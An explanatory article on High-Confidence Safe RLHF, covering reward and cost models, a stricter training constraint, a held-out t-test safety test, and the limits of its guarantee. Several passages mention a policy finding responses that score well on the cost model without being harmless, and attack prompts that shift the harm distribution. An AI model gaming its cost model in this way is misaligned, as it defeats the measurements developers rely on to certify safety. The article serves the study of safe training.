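# High-Confidence Safe RLHF (HC-RLHF): training a language model under a statistical safety test

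## The problem: Safe RLHF limits average harm but does not certify it

High-Confidence Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (HC-RLHF) is a method for fine-tuning a language model to be helpful while keeping its average predicted harm below a chosen threshold. The algorithm returns the model only if it passes a statistical test on prompts not used in its training, and otherwise returns no model. Yaswanth Chittepu, Blossom Metevier, Will Schwarzer, Austin Hoag, Scott Niekum and Philip S. Thomas, of the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Sony AI, developed the method. Their paper, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Guarantees*, appeared in the 2025 *Reinforcement Learning Journal*, and they presented it at the Reinforcement Learning Conference in Edmonton, Canada, that August.

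HC-RLHF extends Safe RLHF, a 2023 method, and takes its statistical safety test from older work on machine learning with probabilistic guarantees.

### Standard RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually has three stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, developers train a pretrained language model on example prompts paired with good responses, so that it learns to follow instructions.

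In the second stage annotators look at two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a function r(x, y) that gives response y to prompt x a single score. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

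Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 point gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 points gives it 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change the probabilities, and a score of zero has no meaning of its own.

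The third stage is the reinforcement learning. Here researchers treat the language model as a policy π, a rule that gives each possible response to a prompt a probability, and adjust it to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the expected reward over prompts and the policy's responses. The second, weighted by β, penalizes the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the supervised model π_ref. The penalty is included because the reward model only approximates human judgment, so a policy that moves too far from π_ref can produce responses that score well but that people would not like.

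With a single score, annotators have to combine everything they care about into one choice. Helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict. For example, a refusal is harmless but doesn't help the person asking.

### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separated helpfulness from harmlessness. Annotators first marked whether each response posed a risk in any of 14 categories, from hate speech to financial crime. They then ranked pairs of responses twice, once on each criterion. For the prompt "How to become a serial killer", a complete and well-organized answer ranks higher on helpfulness, while a refusal ranks higher on harmlessness. Separating the judgments also made the labels more consistent. Annotators agreed with one another 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% when they gave one overall preference.

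The helpfulness rankings train a reward model as before. The harmlessness rankings train a cost model C(x, y), which gives more harmful responses higher scores. Dai and colleagues added loss terms to the cost model that use the safe and unsafe labels, so that a score of zero marks the boundary between safe and unsafe responses.

Ideally no response would ever cost more than zero, and the team began from that condition, C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt and every response the policy might give. Reinforcement learning offers no straightforward way to enforce it. They replaced it with a condition on the average:

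maximize E[r(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ 0.

In practice the limit was adjustable. Safe RLHF set it to 0 in the first round of training and to −3 in the next two. Limiting average harm is weaker than limiting the harm of every response, because many very mild responses can offset a few bad ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2025) call this effect "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. HC-RLHF also limits the average rather than each response.

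To solve the constrained problem Safe RLHF uses a Lagrange multiplier λ, a penalty weight on cost that changes as training goes on. Training alternates between two updates. One adjusts the policy to increase expected reward minus λ times expected cost. The other adjusts λ:

ln λ_new = ln λ + α · λ · (average cost − limit),

where α is a small step size. In the first round λ started at 1 and α was 0.01. With those values, an average cost 2 points above the limit moves λ from 1 to about 1.02, and an average 2 points below it moves λ to about 0.98. The steps compound. While the policy keeps breaking the limit, the penalty grows until reducing cost matters more than gaining reward, and once the policy meets the limit the penalty shrinks and helpfulness gets more weight again. Dai and colleagues compared this with seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100. The lowest and highest weights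 sacrificed one goal to the other, and the moderate ones, 1 and 2, still did worse than the moving multiplier in GPT-4's judgment.

Crowdworkers labelled 53.08% of the responses from Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, as harmful on the Safe RLHF team's evaluation prompts. After three rounds of Safe RLHF, they labelled 2.45% as harmful.

### What a training average leaves open

Safe RLHF adjusts the multiplier using a moving average of the cost model's scores on responses the policy produces during training. This average only estimates what the constraint limits, the expected cost over the whole distribution of prompts, which nobody observes directly.

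A made-up example shows how a sample's average cost can differ from the true average. Suppose a policy's responses have a cost of −1 on 90% of prompts and +12 on the other 10%. The true average cost is −0.9 + 1.2 = +0.3, which is over a limit of zero, so the policy is unsafe. If a random sample of 100 prompts contains seven high-cost prompts instead of the expected ten, the sample average is (−93 + 84) / 100 = −0.09, and the policy appears to meet the limit. About 21% of samples of this size contain seven or fewer high-cost prompts. With 1,000 prompts, the chance of a false pass drops below 1%.

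So the risk depends on how many prompts there are, how much costs vary between them, and how close the true average is to the limit. Safe RLHF does not calculate this risk, so it treats an average cost of −0.09 the same whether it comes from 100 samples or 100,000.

The training procedure probably makes this problem worse. λ falls whenever the estimated harm drops below the limit, so training tends to settle near the limit when harm and helpfulness conflict. There, a small error in the estimate is enough to change whether the policy appears to meet the limit. The policy has also adapted to the same prompts used to estimate its harm, so the estimate may be too low.

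The 2.45% comes from an evaluation that Dai and colleagues ran on prompts outside the training set after the algorithm had finished. Safe RLHF always returns a model, without first requiring it to pass a held-out test with a known chance of error.

Theorists have since worked on other parts of the problem. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes two algorithms that use a multiplier in this way and proves that they converge, at a polynomial rate, to the best policy within the constraints. A convergence proof describes where training leads as samples and iterations grow, but a developer with one finished model and a finite dataset needs to know whether that model is under the limit. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) is closer in spirit to HC-RLHF. It proves that, with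 high probability, every policy run during training meets the constraints, but it does not put a finished model through a separate test.

### The Seldonian framework

The test in HC-RLHF comes from *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, a paper by Philip Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues published in *Science* in November 2019. Thomas is also an author of HC-RLHF. The *Science* paper calls its algorithms Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. In Asimov's fiction, three absolute laws are supposed to keep robots from harming people, but they fail. Thomas and colleagues think the laws fail because they are absolute, and imagine that Seldon's own problem would have called for probabilistic constraints. UMass' *AI Safety*, the group's page for general readers, justifies such constraints on practical grounds, because an algorithm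 that had to be certain of never causing harm could never act.

A Seldonian algorithm has to satisfy

Pr(g(alg(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

D is the full dataset given to the algorithm, and alg(D) is the model it returns. The function g measures undesirable behavior, and a model is unsafe if its g value is above zero. The user chooses δ, the largest acceptable probability that the algorithm returns an unsafe model. In HC-RLHF, g is the model's expected cost minus τ, the highest expected cost that counts as safe.

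The probability in this guarantee comes from the random draw of the data. A given model is either safe or unsafe, so the guarantee applies to the procedure rather than to any one model. If many teams each drew a fresh dataset and ran the same algorithm, at most a fraction δ of them should end up with an unsafe model. A developer who runs the algorithm once relies on that bound much as a patient relies on the known error rate of a medical test.

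Nor is it enough to check each model at confidence 1 − δ and keep one that passes. Thomas and colleagues point out that with many models to choose from, the probability of returning an unsafe one can rise to δ times their number. With δ = 0.1 and five models checked on the same data, that is as much as 50%. Their regression algorithms avoid this with three parts:

1. The algorithm splits the data into two sets.
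2. Candidate selection uses the first set to find one model that should perform well and also seems likely to pass the coming test.
3. The safety test uses the second set to compute a high-confidence upper bound on g for that one model. The algorithm returns the model only if the bound is at or below zero.

The candidate is chosen without using the second set, so it cannot have adapted to that set. Careless selection makes the candidate more likely to fail the test but does not weaken the guarantee.

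When the candidate fails the safety test, the algorithm returns No Solution Found (NSF), which counts as safe by definition. This makes sense when there is a fallback, such as an existing model or a doctor's current treatment plan. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that the framework may not suit applications that need a decision every time. They also note that an algorithm could trivially meet the safety requirement by always returning NSF. How often an algorithm returns a usable model is therefore as important as how rarely it returns an unsafe one.

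One of their experiments used the records of 43,303 students in Brazil to predict each student's grade point average over the first three semesters of university, on a four-point scale, from nine entrance exam scores. The team defined undesirable behavior as a gap of more than 0.05 points between the average prediction errors for women and for men, and set δ to 0.05. Three standard methods (linear regression, a neural network and a random forest) produced gaps of 0.27 or 0.28 points, predicting grades too low for women and too high for men. The Seldonian version of linear regression kept the gap to 0.03 points and never returned NSF, but its prediction errors were slightly larger overall.

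The same experiment included ordinary regression with a fixed penalty on the gap, a setup similar to RLHF. The gap was still 0.26 with a penalty weight of 0.1. A weight of 1 reduced it to 0.04, inside the limit, but the spread of the results indicated that this setting would break the limit more often than δ allowed. A user could not have known in advance which weight to pick. When the team used the weight of 0.1 inside the Seldonian algorithm, the gap was 0.03, because the algorithm's own constraint kept it within the limit.

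This experiment is weak evidence about the failure probability because its 43,303 training sets were almost identical, each leaving out only one student. A companion experiment gives stronger evidence. The team drew 250 training sets at each of several sizes and predicted only whether a student's average would reach 3.0, under five definitions of fairness. The Seldonian algorithms' failure rates stayed below 5% throughout, but with little data the algorithms often returned no model.

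The amount of data these algorithms need depends on the bound they use. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any distribution of bounded values but gives wide margins, while Student's t-test gives narrower ones but assumes that the sample average is normally distributed. On a synthetic hiring task, the version with Hoeffding's inequality needed about 300,000 data points to return a model more than half the time, while the version with the t-test needed about 10,000. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on such an assumption quasi-Seldonian, because their guarantee is only approximate when the assumption is not quite true. HC-RLHF uses the t-test.

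### The HC-RLHF procedure in outline

HC-RLHF puts the Seldonian structure around the reward and cost models of Safe RLHF. It runs as follows:

1. Developers train a reward model on helpfulness comparisons and a cost model on harmfulness comparisons.
2. They set aside part of the prompts for the safety test. In the main experiments this part held 4,000 data points.
3. They train a candidate model on the remaining prompts to maximize reward under a limit stricter than τ. The extra strictness allows for the uncertainty in the cost estimate and makes it likelier that the candidate will pass.
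4. The candidate responds to the held-out prompts, the cost model scores the responses, and a t-test turns the scores into an upper confidence bound on average cost.
5. If the bound is no higher than τ, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns NSF.

If the t-test's assumption holds, this procedure provably returns an unsafe model with probability at most δ. The experiments use δ = 0.1, which allows up to a one-in-ten chance that a run ends with a model whose true average cost is above the threshold.

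## Training the candidate model under a stricter cost limit

### Data

In the HC-RLHF preprint, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) applied the method to three small open models: Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and LLaMA3.2-3B. They first fine-tuned each model on Alpaca, an open dataset of instructions and responses also used in Safe RLHF, to produce the supervised model π_ref.

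HC-RLHF trains its reward and cost models on BeaverTails, the 2023 dataset from which Safe RLHF took its labelling method. HC-RLHF uses the dataset's separate rankings for helpfulness and harmfulness but not its safe and unsafe labels.

The reinforcement learning stage needs only prompts, because the policy generates the responses and the two learned models score them. The experiment that varied the threshold used 72,000 data points for training, so the 4,000 in the safety set were about 5% of the total.

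### The cost model and the meaning of zero

HC-RLHF trains its cost model with the plain Bradley-Terry loss:

L_plain = −E[log σ(C(x, y⁺) − C(x, y⁻))],

where y⁺ is the response that annotators ranked as more harmful. The loss is small when y⁺ has a much higher cost than y⁻.

Safe RLHF adds two terms:

L_Safe RLHF = L_plain − E[log σ(s⁺ · C(x, y⁺)) + log σ(s⁻ · C(x, y⁻))].

Here s⁺ and s⁻ are the labels of the two responses, +1 for unsafe and −1 for safe. An unsafe response with a cost of −2 adds 2.13 to this loss, while the same response with a cost of +2 adds 0.13. Training therefore pushes the costs of unsafe responses above zero and the costs of safe ones below it.

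Dai and colleagues derived these terms from the Bradley-Terry model by imagining a borderline response with a cost of zero. An unsafe response should rank as more harmful than the borderline one. Under the model, this ranking has probability σ(C − 0) = σ(C), where C is the unsafe response's cost. Each safe or unsafe label therefore acts as an additional comparison with the borderline response. Chittepu and colleagues omit these terms, which they describe as artificially inflating the costs of harmful responses and deflating those of harmless ones.

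Without the extra terms, the cost scale has no fixed zero. As with the reward model, the loss depends only on differences between costs, so adding a constant b to every cost doesn't change it, and the rankings can't determine b. The constant can even differ between prompts, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. Adding 5 to the cost of every response to a prompt about weapons and subtracting 5 for every prompt about taxes wouldn't change the loss, but it could change a policy's average cost. In practice, a single network scores the responses to all prompts, which probably keeps these shifts from being arbitrary, but the loss doesn't prevent them.

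Safe RLHF tests this in its appendix. Dai and colleagues trained a cost model with the plain loss on their first round of data. It ranked 69.5% of test pairs correctly but matched only 55.4% of the safe and unsafe labels, not much better than chance. Safe and unsafe responses had such similar costs that the team could find no workable threshold between them. With the extra terms, the first-round cost model ranked 74.47% of pairs correctly and matched 95.62% of the labels. These cost models used a different base model and different data from HC-RLHF's, so the figures may not carry over. But if the costs of safe and unsafe responses overlap that much, moving the threshold up or down will not separate them.

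*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same laboratory, also trained a cost model on BeaverTails with the plain loss. The reference model, Qwen2.5-3B fine-tuned on Alpaca, had an average cost of about 0, which suggests where zero falls in practice. One possible reason is a small penalty on squared scores that Safe RLHF used in its second and third rounds. Since the plain loss does not depend on the constant b, even a weak penalty of this kind would set b to a value that centers the training costs on zero.

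If HC-RLHF's cost model behaves the same way, then τ = 0 requires only that the trained model be no more harmful on average than the supervised model it started from. This is a weak requirement on prompts like these, since the cost model classified only 55% of the supervised model's responses as safe in the 2026 experiments. The HC-RLHF paper nevertheless treats τ = 0 as the threshold beyond which an individual response is harmful, although its training loss does not give zero that meaning.

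A developer would do better to choose τ relative to a measured value, such as the reference model's average cost on prompts outside the safety set, or the costs of responses that people have checked by hand. Chittepu and colleagues took the first approach in 2026 when they set up Safe RLHF as a baseline. They set its limit at −10, 10 points below the reference model's average, and the cost model then classified 93% of the trained model's responses as safe. A gap that large between two responses to the same prompt corresponds to a probability of over 99.99% that annotators would rank the higher-cost one as more harmful.

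### The stricter constraint

Safe RLHF trains against a limit on average cost alone. HC-RLHF adds a multiple of the standard deviation (SD), which measures how much costs vary between responses:

mean(C) + K · SD(C) ≤ τ.

Both statistics are estimates from sampled responses. The multiplier K depends on the failure probability δ and on two sample sizes:

K = 4 · t(B) / √B + 2 · t(n_s) / √n_s.

B is the batch size at each training step, and n_s is the number of prompts in the safety set. t(n) is the 1 − δ quantile of Student's t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which is about 1.3 for the sample sizes here when δ = 0.1. The formula uses only the size of the safety set, so the prompts in the set stay unseen until the test.

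With multipliers of 1 instead of 4 and 2, each term would be an ordinary t-test margin for a sample of that size. Chittepu and colleagues inflate the margins because repeated evaluation on the training prompts makes the estimated cost too low, an instance of the multiple comparisons problem. They chose 4 and 2 empirically, because these values gave a good balance of safety and helpfulness in experiments.

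The paper gives a batch of 32 responses on each of four GPUs but does not specify whether B is 32 or the combined 128. For δ = 0.1 and n_s = 4,000, the two readings give

- B = 32: K = 4 × 1.31 / 5.66 + 2 × 1.28 / 63.2 ≈ 0.93 + 0.04 = 0.97
- B = 128: K = 4 × 1.29 / 11.3 + 2 × 1.28 / 63.2 ≈ 0.46 + 0.04 = 0.50

The safety test also adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the average cost, but its coefficient is only 1.28 / 63.2, or about 0.02. Training is therefore roughly 25 or 50 times as strict in this respect. For a policy whose costs have a standard deviation of 5 points, with τ = 0, the difference looks like this:

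| Stage | Coefficient on SD | Highest average cost allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Training, B = 32 | 0.97 | −4.8 |
| Training, B = 128 | 0.50 | −2.5 |
| Safety test, 4,000 prompts | 0.02 | −0.1 |

A candidate with an average training cost of −2.5 would pass this test unless its average cost were about 2.4 points higher on new prompts. Sampling error alone is very unlikely to produce such a gap, since the average of 4,000 costs has a standard error of about 0.08 points here. The margin mostly protects against a candidate that has adapted to its training prompts. A smaller K might protect well enough and allow a more helpful model.

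More than nine-tenths of K comes from the batch term, so if B is the combined batch across GPUs, training on more GPUs loosens the safety limit as a side effect. Lowering the failure probability δ from 0.1 to 0.01 with B = 32 would raise K from 0.97 to about 1.81.

Including the standard deviation also makes the limit harder to meet for policies whose costs vary widely. Suppose two policies both have an average cost of −5, but one has a standard deviation of 5 and the other has a standard deviation of 8 because it occasionally gives very harmful responses. With K = 0.97 and τ = 0, the first policy meets the constraint because its average plus K standard deviations is about −0.2, while the second breaks it at about +2.8. Safe RLHF's limit on the average would treat them alike. If costs followed a normal distribution, K = 0.97 would require about 83% of responses to have costs below τ, and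 K = 0.50 would require about 69%. The training constraint therefore partly limits the costs of individual responses, although the safety test afterwards checks little more than the average.

### The policy gradient

To train under this constraint, HC-RLHF uses a Lagrange multiplier λ, as Safe RLHF does. It first folds the KL penalty into the reward of each response:

r̃(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)).

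The combined objective is then

E[r̃] − λ · (E[C] + K · SD[C] − τ).

Training still alternates between updating the policy and updating λ, a procedure called dual ascent. The λ update now uses the average cost plus its margin instead of the average cost alone.

The policy update needs the gradient of the objective, and the standard deviation makes this harder than in Safe RLHF because it belongs to the whole distribution of responses rather than to any one of them. The derivation turns it into a score for each response:

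1. For any score f(x, y), the gradient of its expected value is ∇E[f] = E[f · ∇log π(y | x)]. This identity is the basis of REINFORCE, a 1992 algorithm. It means that sampling responses, scoring them and weighting each one's log-probability gradient by its score gives an estimate of the gradient.
2. Applied to the reward and the average cost, the identity gives E[(r̃ − λC) · ∇log π]. The KL term inside r̃ also depends on the policy, but the extra gradient this creates averages to zero.
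3. Write μ for E[C]. The standard deviation is SD = √(E[C²] − μ²), so by the chain rule ∇SD = (∇E[C²] − 2μ · ∇E[C]) / (2 · SD).
4. Applying the identity to E[C²] and E[C] gives ∇SD = E[(C² − 2μC) / (2 · SD) · ∇log π].

Collecting the terms leaves an ordinary REINFORCE gradient, E[R̂ · ∇log π], with an augmented reward in place of the usual one:

R̂ = r̃ − λC − λK · (C² − 2μC) / (2 · SD).

The final formula in the HC-RLHF paper has 2μ as the denominator. This appears to be a misprint, because the line before it has 2 · SD, which is what the chain rule gives. When the average cost is negative, which is the goal of training, dividing by 2μ would reverse the sign of the last term and reward the policy for more variable costs.

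Rewriting C² − 2μC as (C − μ)² − μ² makes the last term easier to interpret. Since μ² is the same for every response, it doesn't affect which responses the update favors. The update therefore applies a penalty of λC for harm and a further penalty of λK(C − μ)² / (2 · SD) for distance from the average.

With λ = 1, K = 0.97, an average cost of −5 and a standard deviation of 5, a response with a cost of +5 gets a total penalty of 14.7, compared with 5 under Safe RLHF's objective at the same λ. A response at the average cost gets a bonus of 5. The bonus rises to 7.6 at a cost of −10 but falls back to 5.3 at −15, because a response that far below the average adds to the spread. With these numbers, making a response less harmful no longer increases its bonus once its cost is below about −10. The safety test has almost no such effect because its coefficient on the standard deviation is very small.

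### Baselines, running estimates and settings

REINFORCE gives noisy gradients because a response can score high or low for reasons unrelated to its quality, such as an easy prompt. Subtracting a baseline from each score reduces the noise. HC-RLHF uses the leave-one-out version, which samples several responses from the policy for each prompt and uses the average score of the others as the baseline for each response. This baseline does not bias the gradient because the responses are sampled independently.

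The experiments use two responses per prompt, so each serves as the baseline for the other, and the gradient estimate for a prompt is

½ · (R̂₁ − R̂₂) · (∇log π(y₁ | x) − ∇log π(y₂ | x)).

The update makes the higher-scoring response more likely and the lower-scoring one less likely, in proportion to the gap between their scores. Any term the two scores share cancels out, including the μ² above. A constant added to every cost also cancels out, since μ would shift by the same amount. The arbitrary zero point of the cost scale therefore affects training only through λ, which depends on how the costs compare with τ.

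The augmented reward requires μ and SD, which must be estimated and change with the policy. Each GPU keeps a queue of its 256 most recent costs, and at each update both values are estimated from the 1,024 costs in all four queues. Each GPU scores 32 responses per batch (two for each of 16 prompts), so its queue covers the last eight batches. The estimates lag slightly behind the current policy but are much steadier than those from one batch. If B in the formula for K were this pooled total of 1,024, K would be about 0.20, still ten times the coefficient in the safety test.

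The KL weight β is 0.1, as in Safe RLHF. HC-RLHF also uses Safe RLHF's other settings unless the paper states otherwise. In all three rounds, Safe RLHF limited sequences to 512 tokens and sampled training responses at a temperature of 1.2, which makes them more varied than the model's default temperature would.

Safe RLHF uses the reinforcement learning algorithm proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains additional critic networks to predict how well a response will turn out. HC-RLHF uses REINFORCE, which treats the whole response as a single action and saves memory by not needing a critic. Chittepu and colleagues trained all the HC-RLHF models on four NVIDIA A100 GPUs. In the same laboratory's 2026 experiments, Safe RLHF needed four A100s because of its critic, while a REINFORCE-based method needed two.

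## Running the safety test and reading its guarantee

### The t-test

In the safety test, the candidate responds to m held-out prompts and the cost model scores each response. Subtracting τ from the score gives an estimate of g, the amount by which the model's average cost exceeds the limit:

ĝᵢ = C(xᵢ, yᵢ) − τ.

The upper confidence bound is

U = mean(ĝ) + t · SD(ĝ) / √m,

where t is the 1 − δ quantile of Student's t-distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. The algorithm releases the candidate if U ≤ 0 and returns NSF otherwise.

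The pseudocode in Chittepu and colleagues' paper omits the subtraction of τ. It sets ĝᵢ to the raw cost and compares the bound with zero, although the paper's definition of g includes −τ. This makes no difference when τ is 0. With τ = −9, one of the values in their experiments, a candidate with an average cost of −5 would pass the printed test despite being 4 points over the limit. The paper allows only thresholds of zero or below, so the omission can only make the test too lenient. UMass Amherst's *Safety Test*, a tutorial page with sample code, correctly computes the bound from estimates of g.

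The candidate model has to write the responses used in the safety test, because any responses stored with the prompts came from other models. It should also use the sampling settings that users will get, because a different temperature changes the probability of each response and therefore changes the policy being tested.

Suppose δ = 0.1, τ = 0, and the costs of 4,000 responses have an average of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 10. Then U = −0.5 + 1.28 × 10 / 63.2 ≈ −0.30, and the algorithm releases the model. With the same average and standard deviation from 100 prompts, U = −0.5 + 1.29 × 10 / 10 ≈ +0.79, and the algorithm returns NSF. This candidate would need about 660 prompts to pass.

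### Hoeffding's inequality

The t-test is exact only if the sample average follows a normal distribution. By the central limit theorem, this is a good approximation in large samples, but it can fail badly in small ones when a few responses account for most of the harm. For example, a policy whose responses have a cost of −0.25 on 99% of prompts and +30 on the other 1% has a true average cost of about +0.05, so it is unsafe at τ = 0. A sample of 100 prompts has a 37% chance of including none of the +30 responses. The measured spread is then zero and the policy passes, so it passes at nearly four times the failure rate that δ allows. With 4,000 prompts, the same policy has less than a 2% chance of passing.

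The HC-RLHF paper's appendix gives an alternative based on Hoeffding's inequality:

U = mean(ĝ) + (b − a) · √(ln(1/δ) / (2m)).

Every value must lie between a and b. If costs in the first example always lie between −30 and 30, then with 4,000 prompts U = −0.5 + 60 × 0.017 ≈ +0.52, and the algorithm returns NSF. The margin is about five times as wide as the t-test's because it depends on the largest possible range of costs instead of the spread in the sample. The candidate would need about 16,600 prompts to pass.

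A cost model can output any number, so a developer using Hoeffding's inequality would have to cap the costs. An upper cap would understate how harmful the worst responses are. The t-test seems a reasonable choice for 4,000 prompts and costs in this range, but less so for a few hundred prompts and rare, severe harms.

### Why the guarantee holds

Theorem 4.2 in the HC-RLHF paper states that, under the normality assumption, the algorithm returns an unsafe model with probability at most δ. The proof is short:

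1. NSF has a g value of 0 by definition, so a run can fail only by releasing a candidate whose true g is above zero.
2. The algorithm releases a candidate only when U ≤ 0. In a failed run, U is therefore below the true g, the value it should bound from above.
3. The held-out prompts are independent draws from the prompt distribution, and training never used them. The same candidate and cost model process each one, so the ĝ values are independent, follow one distribution and have the candidate's true g as their expected value.
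4. For values like these, with a normal average, U falls below the true g with probability at most δ.
5. Every failed run is such a case, so the probability of a failed run is also at most δ.

The guarantee does not depend on how the developer trained the candidate. It holds for any model that is fixed before the test begins, including one trained with Safe RLHF or one that refuses every request.

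### The failure rate and the released models

δ limits the probability that a run releases an unsafe model, counting all runs, including those that return NSF. Among released models alone, the chance of being unsafe can be higher than δ. If δ = 0.1 and 1,000 runs all produce slightly unsafe candidates, up to about 100 may pass the test, and every released model is then unsafe. Near the end of their proof, Chittepu and colleagues conclude that the candidate itself is safe with probability at least 1 − δ, which doesn't follow and isn't needed for the theorem.

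The share of released models that are unsafe depends on how many of the candidates are safe. Suppose 900 of 1,000 candidates are safe and 95% of those pass, while 10% of the 100 unsafe ones pass. The algorithm then releases 865 models, and 10 of them (about 1.2%) are unsafe. A strict training limit can lower this share by making unsafe candidates rarer.

The 10% is also a worst case, for models right at the limit. With 4,000 prompts and a standard deviation of 10, a model with a true average cost of +0.1 passes about 3% of the time, and one with a true average cost of +0.5 passes less than once in 100,000 tries. An unsafe model that passes is therefore likely to be only slightly over the limit.

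A more practical worry is that a developer whose candidate fails will probably change something and test again. If each of five unsafe candidates has a 10% chance of passing and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Reusing the same safety set makes the tests dependent, and the risk can then be as high as 50%. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, left open whether the lower figure, 1 − (1 − δ)ᵏ for k rounds, holds for an earlier algorithm that also repeats a test on shared data.

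A developer can allow for this by setting the number of attempts in advance and dividing δ among them. For five attempts, each test would use δ = 0.02. In the example with 4,000 prompts, this moves the bound from −0.30 to about −0.18, so the candidate still passes. The correction works on a reused safety set only if the developer learns nothing from each test except whether the candidate passed. If the developer reads the failed responses and trains against them, the safety set becomes training data, and the next test needs new prompts.

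### What happens after a failed test

The theorem counts NSF as safe, but Chittepu and colleagues leave the practitioner to decide which model to use, if any. The practitioner may go back to a base model, which has not been through the test and could easily be worse than the candidate it replaces. In the 100-prompt example, the candidate's measured average was under the limit, but it failed because the sample was too small.

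Thomas and colleagues did not need to test the fallback separately in their simulated diabetes experiment, because they defined g as the increase in low blood sugar compared with the patient's current insulin policy. The fallback was to keep that policy, which makes g exactly zero and so meets the constraint.

HC-RLHF could also compare the candidate with the fallback model. Both would answer each held-out prompt, and the t-test would use the difference between their costs. A pass would show, at the chosen confidence, that the candidate is no more harmful on average than the fallback. A developer who wants a real improvement could require the candidate's average cost to be lower by, say, 10 points. The comparison would also remove the problem of the cost model's arbitrary zero, since any offset added to both costs cancels, even if it varies between prompts. The fallback could still be quite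 harmful, so a developer who needs an absolute limit would have to test the fallback against that limit too.

### Changes in the prompts

The guarantee assumes that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the held-out prompts. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that harmful prompts may become more common, or that users may rephrase requests to evade detection. They leave such shifts to future work.

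Suppose a model's responses have an average cost of −5 on ordinary prompts and +10 on attacks. If attacks make up 5% of the safety set, the overall average is −4.25 and the model passes easily at τ = 0. If attacks later make up more than a third of the prompts the model receives, the average rises above zero. For a user who sends only attacks, the average is +10 from the start. The developer can test again on recent prompts, but the new result will apply only to the mix in that sample.

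### The cost model's errors

"Harm" in the guarantee means the cost model's score. If the cost model misses some kind of harm, adding prompts to the test won't reveal it. Using the same cost model for training and testing makes this worse, because training may find responses that score well without being harmless. Held-out prompts don't protect against this, only against a candidate that has adapted to its training prompts.

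A cost model can rank responses correctly and still misestimate their average cost. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, argue that Bradley-Terry models tend to learn roughly symmetric cost distributions, while true costs often have a long tail of very harmful outcomes. The learned average is then too low, so an unsafe policy can appear to meet its cost limit.

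Suppose, for example, that nine responses have a true cost of −1 and a tenth has a true cost of +20, for an average of +1.1. If the cost model gives the tenth response +5 instead, the average falls to −0.4 but the ranking stays the same. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, annotators would pick the tenth response as more harmful 99.75% of the time with a gap of only 6 points, so their choices provide very little information about whether the gap should be 6 or 21.

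Li and colleagues address the problem with a "dead zone", a loss term that pushes the costs of unsafe examples past a positive margin instead of just above zero. They tested it on safe reinforcement learning benchmarks, not on language models, where the size of the problem is less clear. The method also requires safe and unsafe labels, which HC-RLHF does not use.

Tse, Thomas and Niekum (2025) presented a related algorithm, POSTPI, at the same conference as HC-RLHF, in *High-Confidence Policy Improvement from Human Feedback*. Using only preference data, POSTPI has a probability of at most δ of returning a policy that performs worse than a chosen initial policy under the true reward, which is not observed. This is a stronger kind of guarantee than HC-RLHF's because it applies to the true objective, but it is relative to the initial policy and does not set an absolute limit on harm. Tse and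 colleagues tested POSTPI in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated control tasks, and not on language models.

A simpler option for HC-RLHF would be to have people score the candidate's responses to the safety prompts. The t-test would work the same way, and the guarantee would then concern human judgments. This would take a few thousand judgments, a small number compared with the datasets used to train cost models.

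### Safety compensation

Even with a perfect cost model, the test limits only the average cost. Suppose 99% of a model's responses have a cost of −5 and 1% have a cost of +20. The average is −4.75 and the standard deviation is about 2.5, so with 4,000 prompts U is about −4.70 and the model easily passes at τ = 0. A model with 19% of its responses at +20 and the rest at −5 would typically pass too, with U at about −0.05. HC-RLHF's stricter training limit would rule out this second model but still accept the first.

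This is safety compensation. Peng and colleagues call such a model "expected safe" but not "critically safe", which would require every response to have a cost of zero or less. Their alternative, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), published at NeurIPS 2025, changes the penalty from C to max(C, 0), so a very mild response counts as zero and can't offset a harmful one. In each training batch, responses with costs at or below zero contribute only to helpfulness, while the others also incur a penalty. The penalty weight never falls during training, though it has a maximum.

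Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF on two models, using the Safe RLHF team's published reward and cost models as judges:

| Starting model | Method | Average cost | Responses with cost ≤ 0 | Change in average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | +1.01 |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | −1.20 |
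| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | +0.16 |

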